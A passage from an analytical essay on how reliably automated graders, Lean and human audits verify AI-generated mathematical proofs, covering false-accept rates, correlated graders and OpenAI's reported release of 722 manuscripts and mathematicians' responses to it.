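A false-accept rate of 5 percent is also optimistic for difficult proofs. *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* (Liu, 2026) reports tests of OSVerify, a grader in which one agent proposes errors and another decides whether each is real and serious. The tests used a deliberately weak model, gpt-oss-120b, and allowed each grader to reject at most 5 percent of the correct proofs. On proofs for First Proof problems, a grader that read each proof once could meet that limit only by accepting every proof. *Sample, Mix, or Verify?* (Iyengar, 2026) analyzes the verdicts of eight language models on answers to competition problems. The last column below applies the formula to that paper's figures.

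| Grader and material | Correct accepted | Wrong passed | Precision if 10% of candidates are correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| OSVerify with a trained validator, Putnam proofs | at least 95% | 10% | about 50% |
| The same, First Proof problems | at least 95% | 38% | about 22% |
| Vote of 16 readings, First Proof problems | at least 95% | 64% | about 14% |
| One of eight judges chosen at random, competition answers | 93% | 51% | 17% |

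Liu helped develop these tools, and stronger models would presumably do better. But Aletheia's precision on the Erdős problems was 31.5 percent, also well below the hypothetical 67 percent.

The formula treats *f* as a fixed property of the grader, but *f* also depends on the solver. Iyengar compared 17 models on short programming tasks, using the standard tests as the grader and a larger set of tests as the ground truth. The standard tests passed 1.5 percent of the wrong programs written by Vicuna-7B, an early small model, and 31 percent of those written by GPT-4o. Stronger models evidently make mistakes that are harder to catch, so a developer who upgrades the solver can't rely on the false-accept rate measured with the old one.

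### When the solver can try again

Suppose the solver may try each problem up to ten times and the loop stops at the first acceptance. If every attempt at every problem has a 10 percent chance of being correct, precision stays at 67 percent, because the extra tries add correct and wrong results in the same proportion. The loop accepts about 3,060 results in all, of which about 2,040 are correct. Iyengar proves that on any single problem, more tries raise the chance that the grader accepts something but do not change the precision of what it accepts.

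But research problems differ in difficulty. At the other extreme, the solver always writes a correct proof for 400 of the problems and never for the other 3,600. If the grader's mistakes on successive tries are independent, the probability that it passes at least one of ten wrong proofs is 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40 percent.

| Try | Right results accepted | Wrong results accepted | Share right |
|---|---|---|---|
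| First | 360 | 180 | 67% |
| Second | 36 | 171 | 17% |
| Third | 4 | 162 | 2% |
| All ten together | 400 | 1,445 | 22% |

Precision can't exceed 22 percent in this case because there are only 400 right results to find. After two tries, the solver has found nearly all of them, while the number of wrong candidates left has barely fallen.

The independence assumption matters a lot. If the grader wrongly accepted solutions to the same 180 problems on every try, and to no others, ten tries would produce no more false accepts than one, and precision would be 69 percent. But if the solver revises in response to objections, the grader may become more likely to accept a wrong solution with each round.

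Measured difficulties lie between the two extremes. In Iyengar's data, Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model from Meta, solves a competition problem 27 percent of the time on average. If all problems were equally hard, it would solve 96 percent of them within ten tries. It actually solves 61 percent, because it almost never solves 44 of the 128 problems.

Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024), in *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, model this with two types of task, easy and hard. Each rejection makes it more likely that the task is hard, and an acceptance on a hard task is more likely to be false. They give values for another small model, Llama 3.1 8B, on programming tasks. In their model, 58 percent of the tasks are easy, and Llama solves 87 percent of the easy tasks and 13 percent of the hard ones per try. Every correct program passes the tests, and so do a quarter of the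 wrong ones. With these values, wrong programs make up 16 percent of the acceptances on the first try, 42 percent on the second and 58 percent on the third.

Human graders have found the same pattern in mathematics. In *Mining or Synthesis?*, Rao, Yu and colleagues (2026) grouped problems by how many attempts a model needed before an automatic checker had both accepted and rejected an answer. Experts who examined a random sample of the accepted solutions judged 28 percent of them wrong for problems that took two attempts, 35 percent for three or four, and 49 percent for five to eight. This was training data, and many of the faulty solutions probably reached the right answer by luck, through faulty reasoning. A loop that publishes proofs could still record the number of attempts next to each result.

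How many tries are worthwhile depends on how much harm a wrong result does. In the table, if a wrong theorem does as much harm as a right one does good, the first try gains 180 units and the second loses 135. If it does twice as much harm, the first try only breaks even. Stroebl and colleagues ran this calculation on real programs with the cost of computing set to zero. When a wrong program did four times as much harm as a right one did good, the best limit was five tries or fewer for all four models they tested. When the harm was greater still, it could be better not to try at all.

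### Adding a second grader

A second grader with the same *s* and *f* could also read every candidate, with the loop accepting only what both graders accept. If their errors are independent, both accept 0.9², or 81 percent, of the correct candidates and 0.05², or 0.25 percent, of the wrong ones. In the single pass through 4,000 problems, that leaves 324 right results and 9 wrong ones. Precision rises from 67 to 97 percent, but the loop rejects 36 right results that one grader would have accepted.

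Graders that tend to make the same mistakes achieve much less. Let ρ be the correlation between their verdicts, measured separately among the correct candidates and among the wrong ones. It is 0 if one grader's verdict says nothing about the other's, beyond whether the candidate is correct, and 1 if they always agree. For two graders with the same rates, the joint probabilities are

both accept a correct candidate: *s*² + ρ*s*(1 − *s*)

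both accept a wrong candidate: *f*² + ρ*f*(1 − *f*).

With ρ = 0.5, 85.5 percent of right proofs and 2.625 percent of wrong ones pass both graders. That leaves 342 right results and about 95 wrong ones, a precision of 78 percent. A wrong proof that passes the first grader now has a 52.5 percent chance of passing the second, instead of 5 percent.

Statisticians use the same correction for two medical tests on one patient. According to *A tutorial in estimating the prevalence of disease in humans and animals*, assuming the tests are independent is defensible only if they rely on different biology, such as a visual examination of tissue and a test for genetic material. That assumption is harder to defend for two language models that check the same proof for the same kinds of errors, because they are more like two laboratories running the same test.

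*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) measured how large the correlation can be. Among nine language models that labeled 1,000 items, the average correlation between two models' errors was 0.39. All nine were wrong on 51 items, whereas independent errors would have produced less than one such case. A common way to summarize this is the number of independent votes that *n* correlated votes are worth:

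*n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)ρ).

For nine judges at 0.39, the result is about 2.2. Adding more judges with the same correlation could not raise it above 1/0.39, or about 2.6. The study didn't use proofs, and it measured correlation over all items together, so 0.39 is only a rough guide to the ρ in the formulas above.

More votes can lower precision. Iyengar shows that this happens when a majority vote raises the acceptance rate of wrong candidates by a larger factor than that of correct ones. In his data, a third of the wrong competition answers were accepted by at least six of the eight judges. Going from one vote to a majority of nine raised the acceptance of wrong answers by 5 percent and that of right answers by 3 percent, and the measured success rate barely changed. On a set of difficult science questions, the same change cut wrong acceptances by a quarter and raised right ones by 7 percent.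 A developer can't know which case applies without testing the graders on candidates whose correctness is known.

Liu describes how a mathematical proof can pass many checks and still contain an error. He and two coauthors had an AI-assisted proof of the Manin constant conjecture, a problem about elliptic curves that had been open for more than 55 years. Three leading systems found no error in an early draft during 12 rounds of checking. OSVerify, running on an older model, then found an error that affected three places. If each of the 12 rounds had an independent 50 percent chance of missing an error, all of them would miss it only once in 4,096 cases.

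### Results that rest on other results

So far, each result has been counted separately, but errors compound when a theorem relies on earlier results. If it relies on ten, and each has an independent 5 percent chance of being wrong, the chance that all ten are correct is 0.95¹⁰, or about 60 percent. At the hypothetical run's 67 percent precision, that chance would be below 2 percent. For a 99 percent chance that all ten are correct, each could have only about a 0.1 percent chance of being wrong.

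The answer again depends on whether the errors are independent, but Aksu gives limits that hold either way. If no two of the ten errors occur together, the chance that all ten supporting results are sound falls to 50 percent. If the errors always occur together, for example because all ten results use the same false lemma, the chance is 95 percent. Most papers are then safe, but a single mistake invalidates all ten results at once. OpenAI's withdrawal of three manuscripts over one sign error was a small example.

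A new theorem can be true even if a result it relies on is unsound, because it may hold for another reason or somebody may repair the gap. Liu reports that OSVerify found a nontrivial mistake, confirmed by experts, in each of 11 OpenAI preprints, but that the main conclusions survived revision. The 60 percent is therefore the chance that the argument is sound as written, and the chance that its conclusion is true may be considerably higher.

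A system that accumulates its own lemmas faces this problem within a single run. Pharos, a proof-writing system that Liu describes, stored 273 verified facts while looking for a new proof of a known theorem in algebraic geometry, and its final proof used only four. If 5 percent of the stored facts were wrong, four chosen at random would all be correct 81 percent of the time. But the facts in a proof aren't chosen at random. A false lemma may make a difficult theorem easy to prove, so false lemmas may be more common in the final proof than among the stored facts.

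Some mathematicians consider any unknown error rate unacceptable. *The Shape of Math To Come* (2025) imagines a system that writes 100 papers a day, 99 of them correct. A mathematician who wants to build on them has to read all 100 to find the flawed one, and raising the accuracy to 99.999 percent would not change this in principle. The objection is sound for a reader who needs certainty, but mathematicians already rely on a literature with some errors. *Some instructive mathematical errors* (2021) describes an error in a refereed journal that led at least one later author to make more. The essay *Theoretical mathematics* makes the more practical argument that published mathematics is reliable enough to build on without rechecking everything, and that even a few serious errors would force people to spend much more time checking.

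Nobody has a dependable error rate for human-written mathematics to compare with. Rivin (2025), in *From Euler to Today*, ran an automated system on more than 65,000 papers and reports error rates from 3.6 to 13.6 percent, depending on the field. But automated systems can flag errors that aren't there. In *Auditing AI peer reviewers* (2026), a panel checked the flags that AI reviewers raised on clean copies of scientific papers. The panel judged 30 percent of the mathematics flags false in astrophysics and 67 percent in machine learning, compared with 3 percent of flags about general issues.

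### Planting known errors

A developer can measure *f* by secretly adding flawed proofs to the stream and counting how many the grader passes. Adding proofs known to be correct measures *s* in the same way. The share *A* of all ordinary candidates that the grader accepts then reveals π, because *A* = π*s* + (1 − π)*f*, and so

π = (*A* − *f*) / (*s* − *f*).

In the hypothetical single pass, *A* is 540/4,000, or 13.5 percent. If *s* is 90 percent and *f* is 5 percent, π is 10 percent and precision is 67 percent, and no one has to read a new proof to calculate this. But a precise estimate needs many planted errors. If 10 of 200 flawed proofs pass, *f* could plausibly be from 2.4 to 9 percent, which puts precision between 37 and 84 percent even if *s* is known exactly. If 100 of 2,000 pass, the range for precision narrows to about 59 to 73 percent.

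In *Evaluating Research-Level Math Proofs via Strict Step-Level Verification*, a grading agent caught the fatal flaw in all 10 invalid proofs it received and verified 8 of the 11 valid ones. Ten invalid proofs are too few to establish a low false-accept rate, because a grader that accepts 26 percent of invalid proofs would still catch all 10 about 5 percent of the time. The study's other result is useful even with a small sample. Ordinary graders kept accepting the same invalid proofs in three separate trials, so chance alone doesn't explain the errors.

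The planted errors must also resemble the errors the solver makes. Changing a plus to a minus is an easy way to plant an error, but the solver's own mistakes may be subtler. *Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism* (2026) therefore included incorrect proofs that models had written. OpenAI's o3 judged Gemini's proofs with 92 percent accuracy and its own with 81 percent, while Gemini 2.5 Pro was about equally accurate on both.

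Planting false statements like those in BrokenMath among the problems avoids artificial errors, because the solver writes the wrong proofs itself. This tests the whole loop, including the effect of retries, but doesn't measure how often the loop accepts a wrong proof of a true statement. The false statements must also be as plausible as the real problems, or the grader will look better than it is.

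### Making the graders differ

Choosing the second grader from a different model family lowers the correlation but does not eliminate it. *SynthAVE* (2026), a study of automatic labeling for online shops, found an average error correlation of 0.53 between judges from the same family and 0.34 between judges from different families. If those values applied to the two hypothetical graders, switching families would raise precision from 77 to 83 percent, compared with 97 percent for independent graders. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) found that changing the model family, prompt style or training seed did not eliminate shared errors, and that its ten judges provided about as much evidence as 3.5 independent ones. In *SLMJury* (2026), which tested small models as judges, the best jury of three scored 89.61 percent and the best single judge 89.55 percent.

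Graders that use different evidence are more likely to catch different errors. *QED* (2026), which presents an open-source system for writing proofs, reports that a high percentage of strong models' citations had some fault when no separate checker examined them. A program that opens each cited paper can catch an invented theorem that several readers of the proof would accept. In *From Prose to Properties* (2026), a deterministic program checked research claims against recorded evidence and caught all 553 planted faults, while language models given the same evidence caught 58 to 62 percent. The program's advantage depends on someone specifying exactly what the evidence must show for each claim.

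For proofs, Lean is the strongest checker of this type, and nearly all the remaining error comes from mistranslated statements. In the earlier example of 1,000 translated problems, Lean accepted proofs of 45 faithful statements and 50 mistranslated ones, a precision of 47 percent. If people audit the 95 accepted statements, find nine in ten of the mistranslations and reject no faithful statement, five mistranslations remain and precision rises to 90 percent. To reach 99 percent, the auditors would have to miss fewer than one in 100 mistranslations. They can audit after Lean has discarded everything else, so they need to read only 95 statements instead of 1,000 and don't need to read any proofs.

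### Auditing a random sample

The most direct way to estimate precision is for experts to check a random sample of the accepted results. If they check 60 and find no errors, the error rate is probably below 5 percent. At a true rate of 5 percent, the chance of 60 correct results in a row is 0.95⁶⁰, or about 4.6 percent, and at any higher rate it is smaller. More generally, by the rule of three, if *n* sampled cases contain no errors, the upper limit of the 95 percent confidence interval for the error rate is about 3/*n*.

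The hypothetical loop with 67 percent precision would fail such an audit, since about 20 of the 60 audited results would be wrong. If the audit found exactly 20 errors, the estimated error rate would be between about 22 and 47 percent. That range is precise enough to show that nobody should publish the batch, though the other 480 results would still be unchecked.

The rule assumes that the sample is random and that the experts find every error. If the developer picks the 60 most polished papers, finding no errors in them is not evidence about the rest. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects*, a guide to medical evidence, similarly warns that a count of zero is only as reliable as the method used to detect problems. If experts notice 80 percent of the faulty proofs, finding none in 60 papers puts the upper limit on the true error rate at about 6 percent instead of 5. Reading only part of each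 paper weakens the audit much more. *More Claims, Less Evidence* (2026) gives the example of a document with 40 claims, two of them false. An auditor who checks five claims at random misses both false ones 76 percent of the time.

Replacing the experts with language models can also make the results look better than they are. Rao and colleagues had two models check the same kinds of accepted solutions that their human experts had checked. In the group where the experts found 49 percent wrong, one model found 24 percent wrong and the other 13 percent.

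Showing that an error rate is very low requires checking many results. To set an upper limit of 1 percent, experts would have to check about 300 sampled results and find no errors, and a limit of 0.1 percent would take about 3,000. A loop that reached 99 percent precision on the 4,000 hypothetical problems would accept only about 364 results, so experts would have to read most of them to confirm that precision.

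## What happens when humans review last

On October 6, 2026, OpenAI released 722 manuscripts in 372 families, which gave mathematicians about as many results to check as the hypothetical loop would accept at 99 percent precision. Most people outside the company could start reading the proofs only when the files appeared on GitHub. By then OpenAI had finished whatever grading it did before publication, so readers were looking for the errors that grading had missed.

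### How OpenAI produced the results

According to Free Press Journal, a family of manuscripts can contain a main result, companion arguments, consequences and alternative proofs. The 722 manuscripts form 372 families, so 372 is the better count of claimed discoveries. Some of these are full solutions to open problems and others are partial progress.

OpenAI began training the model on August 28, and by September 21 it had solved more than 100 long-standing open problems, according to OpenAI's *Advisory Group on Mathematics and Artificial Intelligence*. Most of the results in the October release came from one fixed procedure, which used about as much computation per result as three hours of thinking by ChatGPT Pro.

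Two of the best-known results are exceptions, so the three-hour average is a poor guide to the time spent on the most famous results. One is a proof of the Hodge conjecture for CM abelian varieties, a special class of geometric objects. The other concerns the Riemann zeta function, whose zeros determine how evenly the prime numbers are spread. The Riemann hypothesis states that all the zeros that matter have real part 1/2, while the claimed result is only that none has a real part above 7/8. People also edited the zeta function paper to make it easier to read.

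OpenAI told Scientific American that nearly every paper came from a single prompt to a single agent, according to Engadget's *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems*. MIT mathematician Andrew Sutherland responded that people should treat this claim as unverified until OpenAI releases the model and others can replicate the results. If a paper came from a single prompt, false accepts could not have accumulated across separate runs on the same problem, but the agent could still have checked and revised its proof many times within one run.

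How OpenAI decided which answers were solutions is less clear. It could use Lean to verify the proofs it formalized. The agent itself, a second model or OpenAI's own mathematicians may have judged the rest. OpenAI describes the manuscripts as raw research data, according to Infobae, and acknowledges that they are at different stages of verification.

| Stage | What OpenAI has disclosed | Missing from its announcement and from press accounts |
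|---|---|---|
| Posing | The model worked on about 4,000 problems | Who or what wrote each problem, and the full list |
| Solving | An internal model, mostly one prompt to one agent, about three hours of Pro compute on average | The model's name and the compute used for each result |
| Grading | Lean formalizations of many proofs | What accepted the other proofs |
| Selecting | The company published results it judged significant enough | Who judged this, by what criteria, and how many solutions were left out |
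| Human review | Public corrections and an internal audit | How much people had read before publication |

OpenAI did not publish the prompts behind the results, according to a Scientific American report cited by International Business Times Australia, though the blogger thezvi has quoted an instruction to the model.

### The suspicion that the model posed some problems

Several mathematicians told Scientific American that they doubted anyone at OpenAI would have thought of some of the questions, because these were very specific or went against what experts believed. They suggested that the model poses problems itself. Infobae reports that OpenAI didn't reply when the magazine asked about this. ČT24 reports that OpenAI's team created the test sets, but that doesn't settle whether the model posed the problems, since a team can create a test set by having a model search papers for open questions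 or invent new ones.

The strange questions may also have a more ordinary origin. *OpenAI Math Collection* (Fortnow, 2026) lists the release's results, including one titled "Borsuk's conjecture fails in dimension nine". Borsuk's conjecture is that any bounded set in *n*-dimensional space can be cut into *n* + 1 pieces of smaller diameter. Mathematicians have known since 1993 that it fails in some high dimensions. Someone could have asked for the lowest dimension in which it fails, and the nine could have come from the model's answer. A result that contradicts expert opinion can arise in the same way, when a person asks the model to settle a conjecture and it finds a counterexample. The consequences and companion results in a family may also answer questions nobody had posed at the start.

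If the model did write some of the problems, its success rate on them would be weak evidence of how well it handles questions that mathematicians bring to it. OpenAI could show where the problems came from by publishing the 4,000 statements with the source of each.

### What the first readers found

Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026) first reported the three withdrawals, which all traced back to one sign error. OpenAI attached a note to each withdrawn paper explaining the gap. It also revised 14 others, repairing proofs, correcting claims, clarifying hypotheses and updating an outdated citation. Alex Townsend, a mathematician at Cornell University, wasn't surprised that an error had spread across several manuscripts. He thought OpenAI should have first announced the manuscripts verified in Lean, according to Infobae.

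Accounts differ on who found the problems. OpenAI said it discovered them in an internal audit, according to Fakti.bg's *OpenAI publishes 722 papers on 372 math problems*. Infobae, citing Scientific American, reports that experts detected a significant error before OpenAI withdrew the papers. Both may be right, since the experts could have worked for OpenAI, or an outsider could have written in during the audit. If OpenAI's audit found the sign error within a day of publication, the same audit could probably have found it before publication.

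The 17 withdrawn or revised papers make up 2.4 percent of the release. This isn't an estimate of its error rate, because by then nobody had read all the other papers or checked a random sample of them. Sutherland expects most of the results to be correct or fixable, but expects some proofs to contain errors, possibly serious ones. He worries mainly about the proofs without a Lean formalization.

The number of proofs with Lean formalizations is uncertain. On October 8, Hindustan Times reported that 127 of the 372 problems, or 34 percent, came with Lean code. According to Fakti.bg, Retraction Watch that day quoted a company representative as saying that OpenAI had published about half of the results without full verification. By October 11, the repository had 719 manuscripts and formalizations for about 42 percent of the main results, according to Techno-Science's *An AI produces 719 novel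 mathematical proofs*. Infobae gave the same percentage in late November. If each problem has one main result, 42 percent is about 156. OpenAI, which had promised to keep adding formalizations, may have added about 30 in three days, or the two counts may use different units.

Kevin Buzzard, a number theorist at Imperial College London and a prominent Lean user, went through 30 manuscripts in his area, all of which OpenAI had judged significant enough to publish. He told New Scientist that only seven seemed relevant to him and only one was formally verified, Infobae reports. "Relevant" may reflect Buzzard's own interests, and 30 papers from one field don't show how papers in other fields would fare, but his reading is a rare outside check on the selection stage. It also suggests that formalization is unevenly spread, since the verified share is well below 42 percent whether he meant one of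 the 30 or one of the seven.

Readers disagreed about the writing, probably in part because they had looked at different papers. Melissa Lee, a mathematician at Monash University, wrote in Information Age that a senior colleague had looked up one of his favorite problems, found the paper unintelligible and, as a journal editor, would have thrown it away. Roland Bauerschmidt of New York University reacted similarly to some of the texts and would probably have deleted them if a stranger had emailed them. Hector Pasten of the Pontifical Catholic University of Chile noticed that the papers he looked at cited other authors better.

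The most enthusiastic comments were about the results. Alex Kontorovich of Rutgers University wrote that a person who had proved the result on the zeta function would get "an instant Fields Medal", according to Hindustan Times' *AI Solved One Math Problem and Everyone Freaked Out*. He was judging how important the theorem would be, and that judgment doesn't depend on whether the proof has survived a careful reading.

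### The missing denominator

OpenAI has disclosed more over time about how many problems and attempts lie behind its published successes. When it published ten results on August 1, 2026, it disclosed nothing about failures. The results came from an internal version of Astra, the model it released in September, and concerned problems whose main question had seen no progress for at least a decade. OpenAI said that the model found the arguments, people used the same model to turn them into manuscripts, and the model then formalized the results (quoted in thezvi's *OpenAI's Unreleased Model Astra Solves Ten Major Open Mathematics Problems*). The repository's metadata gave the review status as "agent-reviewed", according to noze's *Ten mathematical results with a Lean certificate* (2026).

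OpenAI put the total cost of the tokens (the units of text a model processes) needed to find the solutions at roughly $2,000. Willison (2026) misread this as less than $2,000 per problem, which is up to ten times as much. He also pointed out that OpenAI hadn't disclosed how many problems it had spent similar amounts on without solving them. Including those failures could raise the cost per solution by as much as the misreading did. If the model had tried 100 problems at $200 each and solved ten, the tokens would have cost $20,000, or $2,000 per solution.

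In September, OpenAI announced its 100-plus solutions without identifying the problems. The October release included the papers and the total number of problems, about 4,000. The model's success rate isn't 372 divided by 4,000, or 9.3 percent. The model may have solved many more problems that OpenAI considered too minor to publish, some published solutions may be wrong, and one problem may have led to several families.

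Even a correct average would not show how often the model solves hard problems, which is what mathematicians most want to know. Suppose the model solved 75 percent of 400 fairly easy problems and 2 percent of the other 3,600. That makes 300 + 72 = 372 successes, the same total as if it had solved 9.3 percent at every level of difficulty, but a mathematician with a hard problem would have only a 2 percent chance of getting a solution. This is why the advisory group AGMAI wants labs to count failures on problems of comparable difficulty.

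The time estimate has the same gap. OpenAI's figure of three hours is for the average result. If the model spent three hours on each of the 4,000 problems, it used 12,000 hours, or about 32 hours per published family. Those 32 hours would still be cheap compared with a research mathematician's time, but they would be more than ten times OpenAI's figure.

For a proof without a formalization, the failures also affect how likely it is to be correct, because precision depends on the share of candidates that are right. Readers can't estimate that share if they know neither how many problems the model failed to solve nor how often its answers failed grading. All ten August results had Lean proofs, so for them the missing failure counts mainly affect what readers can infer about the model's ability.

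Sutherland wants OpenAI to publish the problems its model failed to solve, which he considers part of open science. Such a list could show other researchers where current methods fail. OpenAI might have a reason to keep it private, since a company can reuse unsolved problems to test later models, and a published list could end up in those models' training data. OpenAI could avoid this by publishing an encrypted list now and the key later, as First Proof's organizers did with their answers.

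Epoch AI regards results such as the May 2026 AI-generated disproof of Erdős's unit-distance conjecture as proof that AI can make highly significant contributions. It offers its collection of open problems as "something of a 'denominator'", because people fixed the list in advance and every problem on it that a model can't solve counts as a failure.

### Why review is slow

The second round of First Proof gives a rough idea of how much reading the October release requires. Thirty specialists graded most of the 39 solutions in two days, which is about one and a half days of one person's work per solution. At that rate, the 719 remaining manuscripts would take one person more than four years. They would probably take much longer, since the First Proof problems had short human proofs and many of OpenAI's papers are far longer.

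Very few of the more than 8,000 mathematicians who signed an open letter about AI in September could referee any particular paper, so adding reviewers from other fields hardly helps. Four years of work split among all of them would take about an hour each, but a specialist in fluid equations can't check a proof about elliptic curves in an hour. The few people who can are likely to be asked about several papers at once.

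Mathematicians have to find the proofs that concern them before they can read them. Álvaro Lozano-Robledo of the University of Connecticut found even going through the abstracts overwhelming, according to Infobae, although OpenAI had supplied a guide of about 40 pages. Fortnow helped his own field by sorting 103 families, with 188 papers, into theoretical computer science, combinatorics and related areas as of October 7, and he marked the families that had a Lean formalization.

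Readers who can't check everything tend to start with the famous problems. Errors in those proofs will probably be found first, while a wrong proof of an obscure statement may go unread until somebody wants to use it. Starting with the formalized results saves time, but it delays review of the unformalized proofs, where a reader is more likely to find a mistake.

Language models can help with the sorting, but their verdicts also need checking. When Lee asked GPT-5.6 Sol, one of OpenAI's own models, about the release, it called at least one of the high-profile results "a serious hallucination". She presents this as a sign of how confusing the papers are. The model's verdict is weak evidence that the result is false, because models that review mathematics also raise many false alarms.

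AGMAI describes the burden on mathematicians as a negative externality, meaning a harm to people who had no part in the decision. Mathematicians can't always avoid it by ignoring the papers. A doctoral student who has spent two years on one of the 372 problems needs to know whether the claimed solution is correct, because she may need a new topic if it is. Checking the proof may take her months and won't earn her a thesis.

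Mathematicians had warned about this before the release. The Leiden Declaration of June 2026, which 16 researchers drafted and the International Mathematical Union endorsed, argues that plausible but unreliable proofs put reviewers under growing pressure. Leslie Ann Goldberg, head of computer science at the University of Oxford, added that inaccurate drafts are easy to produce and could clutter the literature, according to The Indian Express' *Why hundreds of mathematicians have backed a declaration against unchecked AI use*.

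A fast producer can also push other people to publish sooner. According to Hindustan Times, mathematicians who had heard rumors of the October release hurried to post their own AI-assisted work in the days before it, so that OpenAI wouldn't publish first. Authors who fear losing priority have less time to check their proofs, so the release may have made papers from outside OpenAI less careful.

Universities could make the work more attractive by giving credit for it. Thirty-two mathematicians from academia, government and industry met at Harvard on October 22 and 23. They recommended that academic incentives change as the relative value of different kinds of scholarly work changes (Harvard CMSA, *Report of Summit on Math Research in the Age of AI*, 2026). They also want formal proof to supplement existing practice, with subject experts guiding the formal libraries. Their recommendations for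 hiring and evaluation would take time, and they acknowledge that many of the changes may temporarily add to the burden on faculty.

### What the Advisory Group asked for

AGMAI began when OpenAI approached several mathematicians about an external advisory board. They and the company agreed to form an independent group instead. Its nine members, who include Timothy Gowers, Martin Hairer and Edward Witten, are unpaid. AGMAI has no power over any company's decisions. OpenAI has also ruled out taking the group's advice on how fast to pursue new results, according to NPR.

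The group asked the mathematical community what a responsible release would look like and received more than 600 replies. Its September 29 recommendations separate papers that a mathematician fully understands from papers that nobody understands yet. The first kind should follow the usual route of a preprint, a journal submission and talks. The table compares the October release with the group's opening request and its recommendations for the second kind.

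| Recommendation | What OpenAI did | Met? |
|---|---|---|
| Stop testing advanced problems on models the public can't use | Declined | No |
| Search the literature and cite the papers that introduced each idea | Included citations, which Pasten found better than before, and promised further improvement | Partly |
| Write each proof as a conventional, readable paper | Published texts of very uneven quality and promised better ones | Partly |
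| Use a scholarly repository that no AI lab controls, with permanent identifiers and a record of changes | Used its own GitHub repository, kept earlier versions and began looking for community-hosted alternatives | Partly |
| Give the model's name, prompts, reasoning summary, time and cost for each result | Gave ten reasoning summaries and an average compute figure | Mostly no |
| Formalize proofs as far as possible and state what has been formalized | Formalized about 42 percent of the main results by October 11 and promised more | Partly |
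| Document how AI came to work on each problem, how the problems were chosen and how many comparable ones failed | Gave a total of about 4,000 problems | Mostly no |
| Pay for the work of understanding the results, with existing nonprofits distributing the money | Promised to fund workshops, conferences and special programs, without dates | Too early to judge |

OpenAI had a week between the recommendations and the release, which is little time to rewrite 722 papers or formalize the remaining proofs. AGMAI accepted that current models might not match human standards of attribution and exposition, though it expected labs to do their best. Where formalization would cause an unacceptable delay, it asked only for a clear statement of what had been formalized. But OpenAI must already have had the prompts, the model's name and the list of problems, so lack of time doesn't explain why it withheld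 them.

Press reports have also confused the group's role. Engadget wrote that AGMAI had confirmed the results, but International Business Times Australia reports that the group has not endorsed them. The group's task was to advise on how to publish the results. ČT24 reports that on the evening of the release, the group called the publication the beginning of the process of human understanding.

### Whether labs should do this at all

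Of AGMAI's requests, OpenAI openly rejected only the first, that labs stop testing advanced problems on private models. It said it needs to keep evaluating its internal models on mathematics and other sciences to develop tools for those fields faster. It also says it is working to release the model. Releasing it would partly answer the group's objection, which concerns models that other scientists can't use.

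The group fears a two-tier system in which labs get ahead of everyone else, according to the Indian Express article *‘Mathematicians did not ask for this’*. In a post about the recommendations, Capucci (2026) approved of the request to stop and noted the group's view that labs would help mathematics more by giving all mathematicians equitable access to their best models. Mathematicians with access could choose the problems themselves and would have a reason to read the answers. They could also test OpenAI's claim that a single prompt is enough.

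On September 11, after the Navier–Stokes announcement, 25 Fields Medalists raised a broader objection in a public letter, *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics*. Three more medalists signed later, bringing the total to 28. They argue that labs that test models on open problems may close off a line of inquiry too early, without producing the techniques and questions that mathematicians would have found along the way. In their view, a problem is valuable largely for what people learn while trying to solve it.

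The argument is weaker the more people can learn from the machine's proof. It is most convincing for a paper that specialists can't follow, because the problem has lost its attraction and they have learned nothing from the solution. It is less convincing for the unit-distance disproof from May, which has already inspired further work in mathematics and theoretical computer science, according to OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science*. Hairer, who signed the letter and is a member of AGMAI, told Hindustan Times that a problem's importance ultimately depends on the new avenues it opens. By that standard, it is too early to judge most of the October results.

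The Association for Human Mathematics, a professional organization, is more critical. It reportedly has 752 members, who pledge not to work with commercial AI companies or publish AI-generated mathematical writing. Two days after the release, it rejected OpenAI's claim that the papers advance the subject and called the publication of over 700 files at once a demonstration of power. It urged mathematicians to stop working with the company. If they stopped, OpenAI would lose some of the outside expertise it needs to find errors, but the mathematicians would no longer be checking work unpaid for a company whose practices they oppose.

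Infobae reports that Michael Douglas of Harvard University sees the same release as the start of a new era for mathematics and mathematical physics, and ranks it above the Navier–Stokes solution. The critics mostly object to how OpenAI published the theorems, which could still be as important as he thinks. Sutherland, for instance, expects most of the proofs to hold up but wants to see the failures.

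### The Yang–Mills proof

OpenAI arranged a review before publication for one of its next results. On October 26, it announced a proof of the Kakeya conjecture in every dimension, a disproof of the Exponential Time Hypothesis (an assumed limit on how fast algorithms can solve a certain problem) and a proof that Yang–Mills theory exists. Yang–Mills theory underpins much of particle physics, and "exists" means that it has a sound mathematical foundation. OpenAI released the model's output for the first two results so that experts could begin to study it. It withheld the 1,147-page Yang–Mills proof and gave it to what it calls a "shepherding committee" of five physicists.

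According to Hindustan Times, the committee wants to be convinced that the proof is correct before releasing it. This spares other mathematicians from working through a proof that may be found wrong within a week, and the committee can ask OpenAI for a clearer version before anyone else reads it. Journals offer similar protection by having referees read papers before publication.

OpenAI announced the result before the review had finished, so people who work on the problem have to take account of a claim they can't examine. The five-person committee is also very small for the job. At ten pages a day, one reader would need about 115 working days to read the argument once. The members could divide the pages, but then nobody would have read the whole argument, and they could miss an error that arises when page 900 uses a lemma from page 50 under slightly different conditions.

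It is also unclear whether the committee has the right expertise. Many physicists take the theory's existence for granted because its predictions match experiments, and it is mainly mathematicians who want a proof. Physicists who know the theory well may be the best judges of whether the model has constructed the right object, but checking over 1,000 pages of estimates takes a different skill. Mathematicians outside the committee will want to check the estimates themselves before they accept the result.

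At a meeting at the Royal Society in London on October 29, many mathematicians criticized the labs for flooding the field with nearly impenetrable papers and for keeping details of new results secret. Both practices prevent outsiders from judging a claim when they first hear of it. Readers can at least look for errors in the October papers, but only OpenAI and the people it has chosen can examine the Yang–Mills proof.
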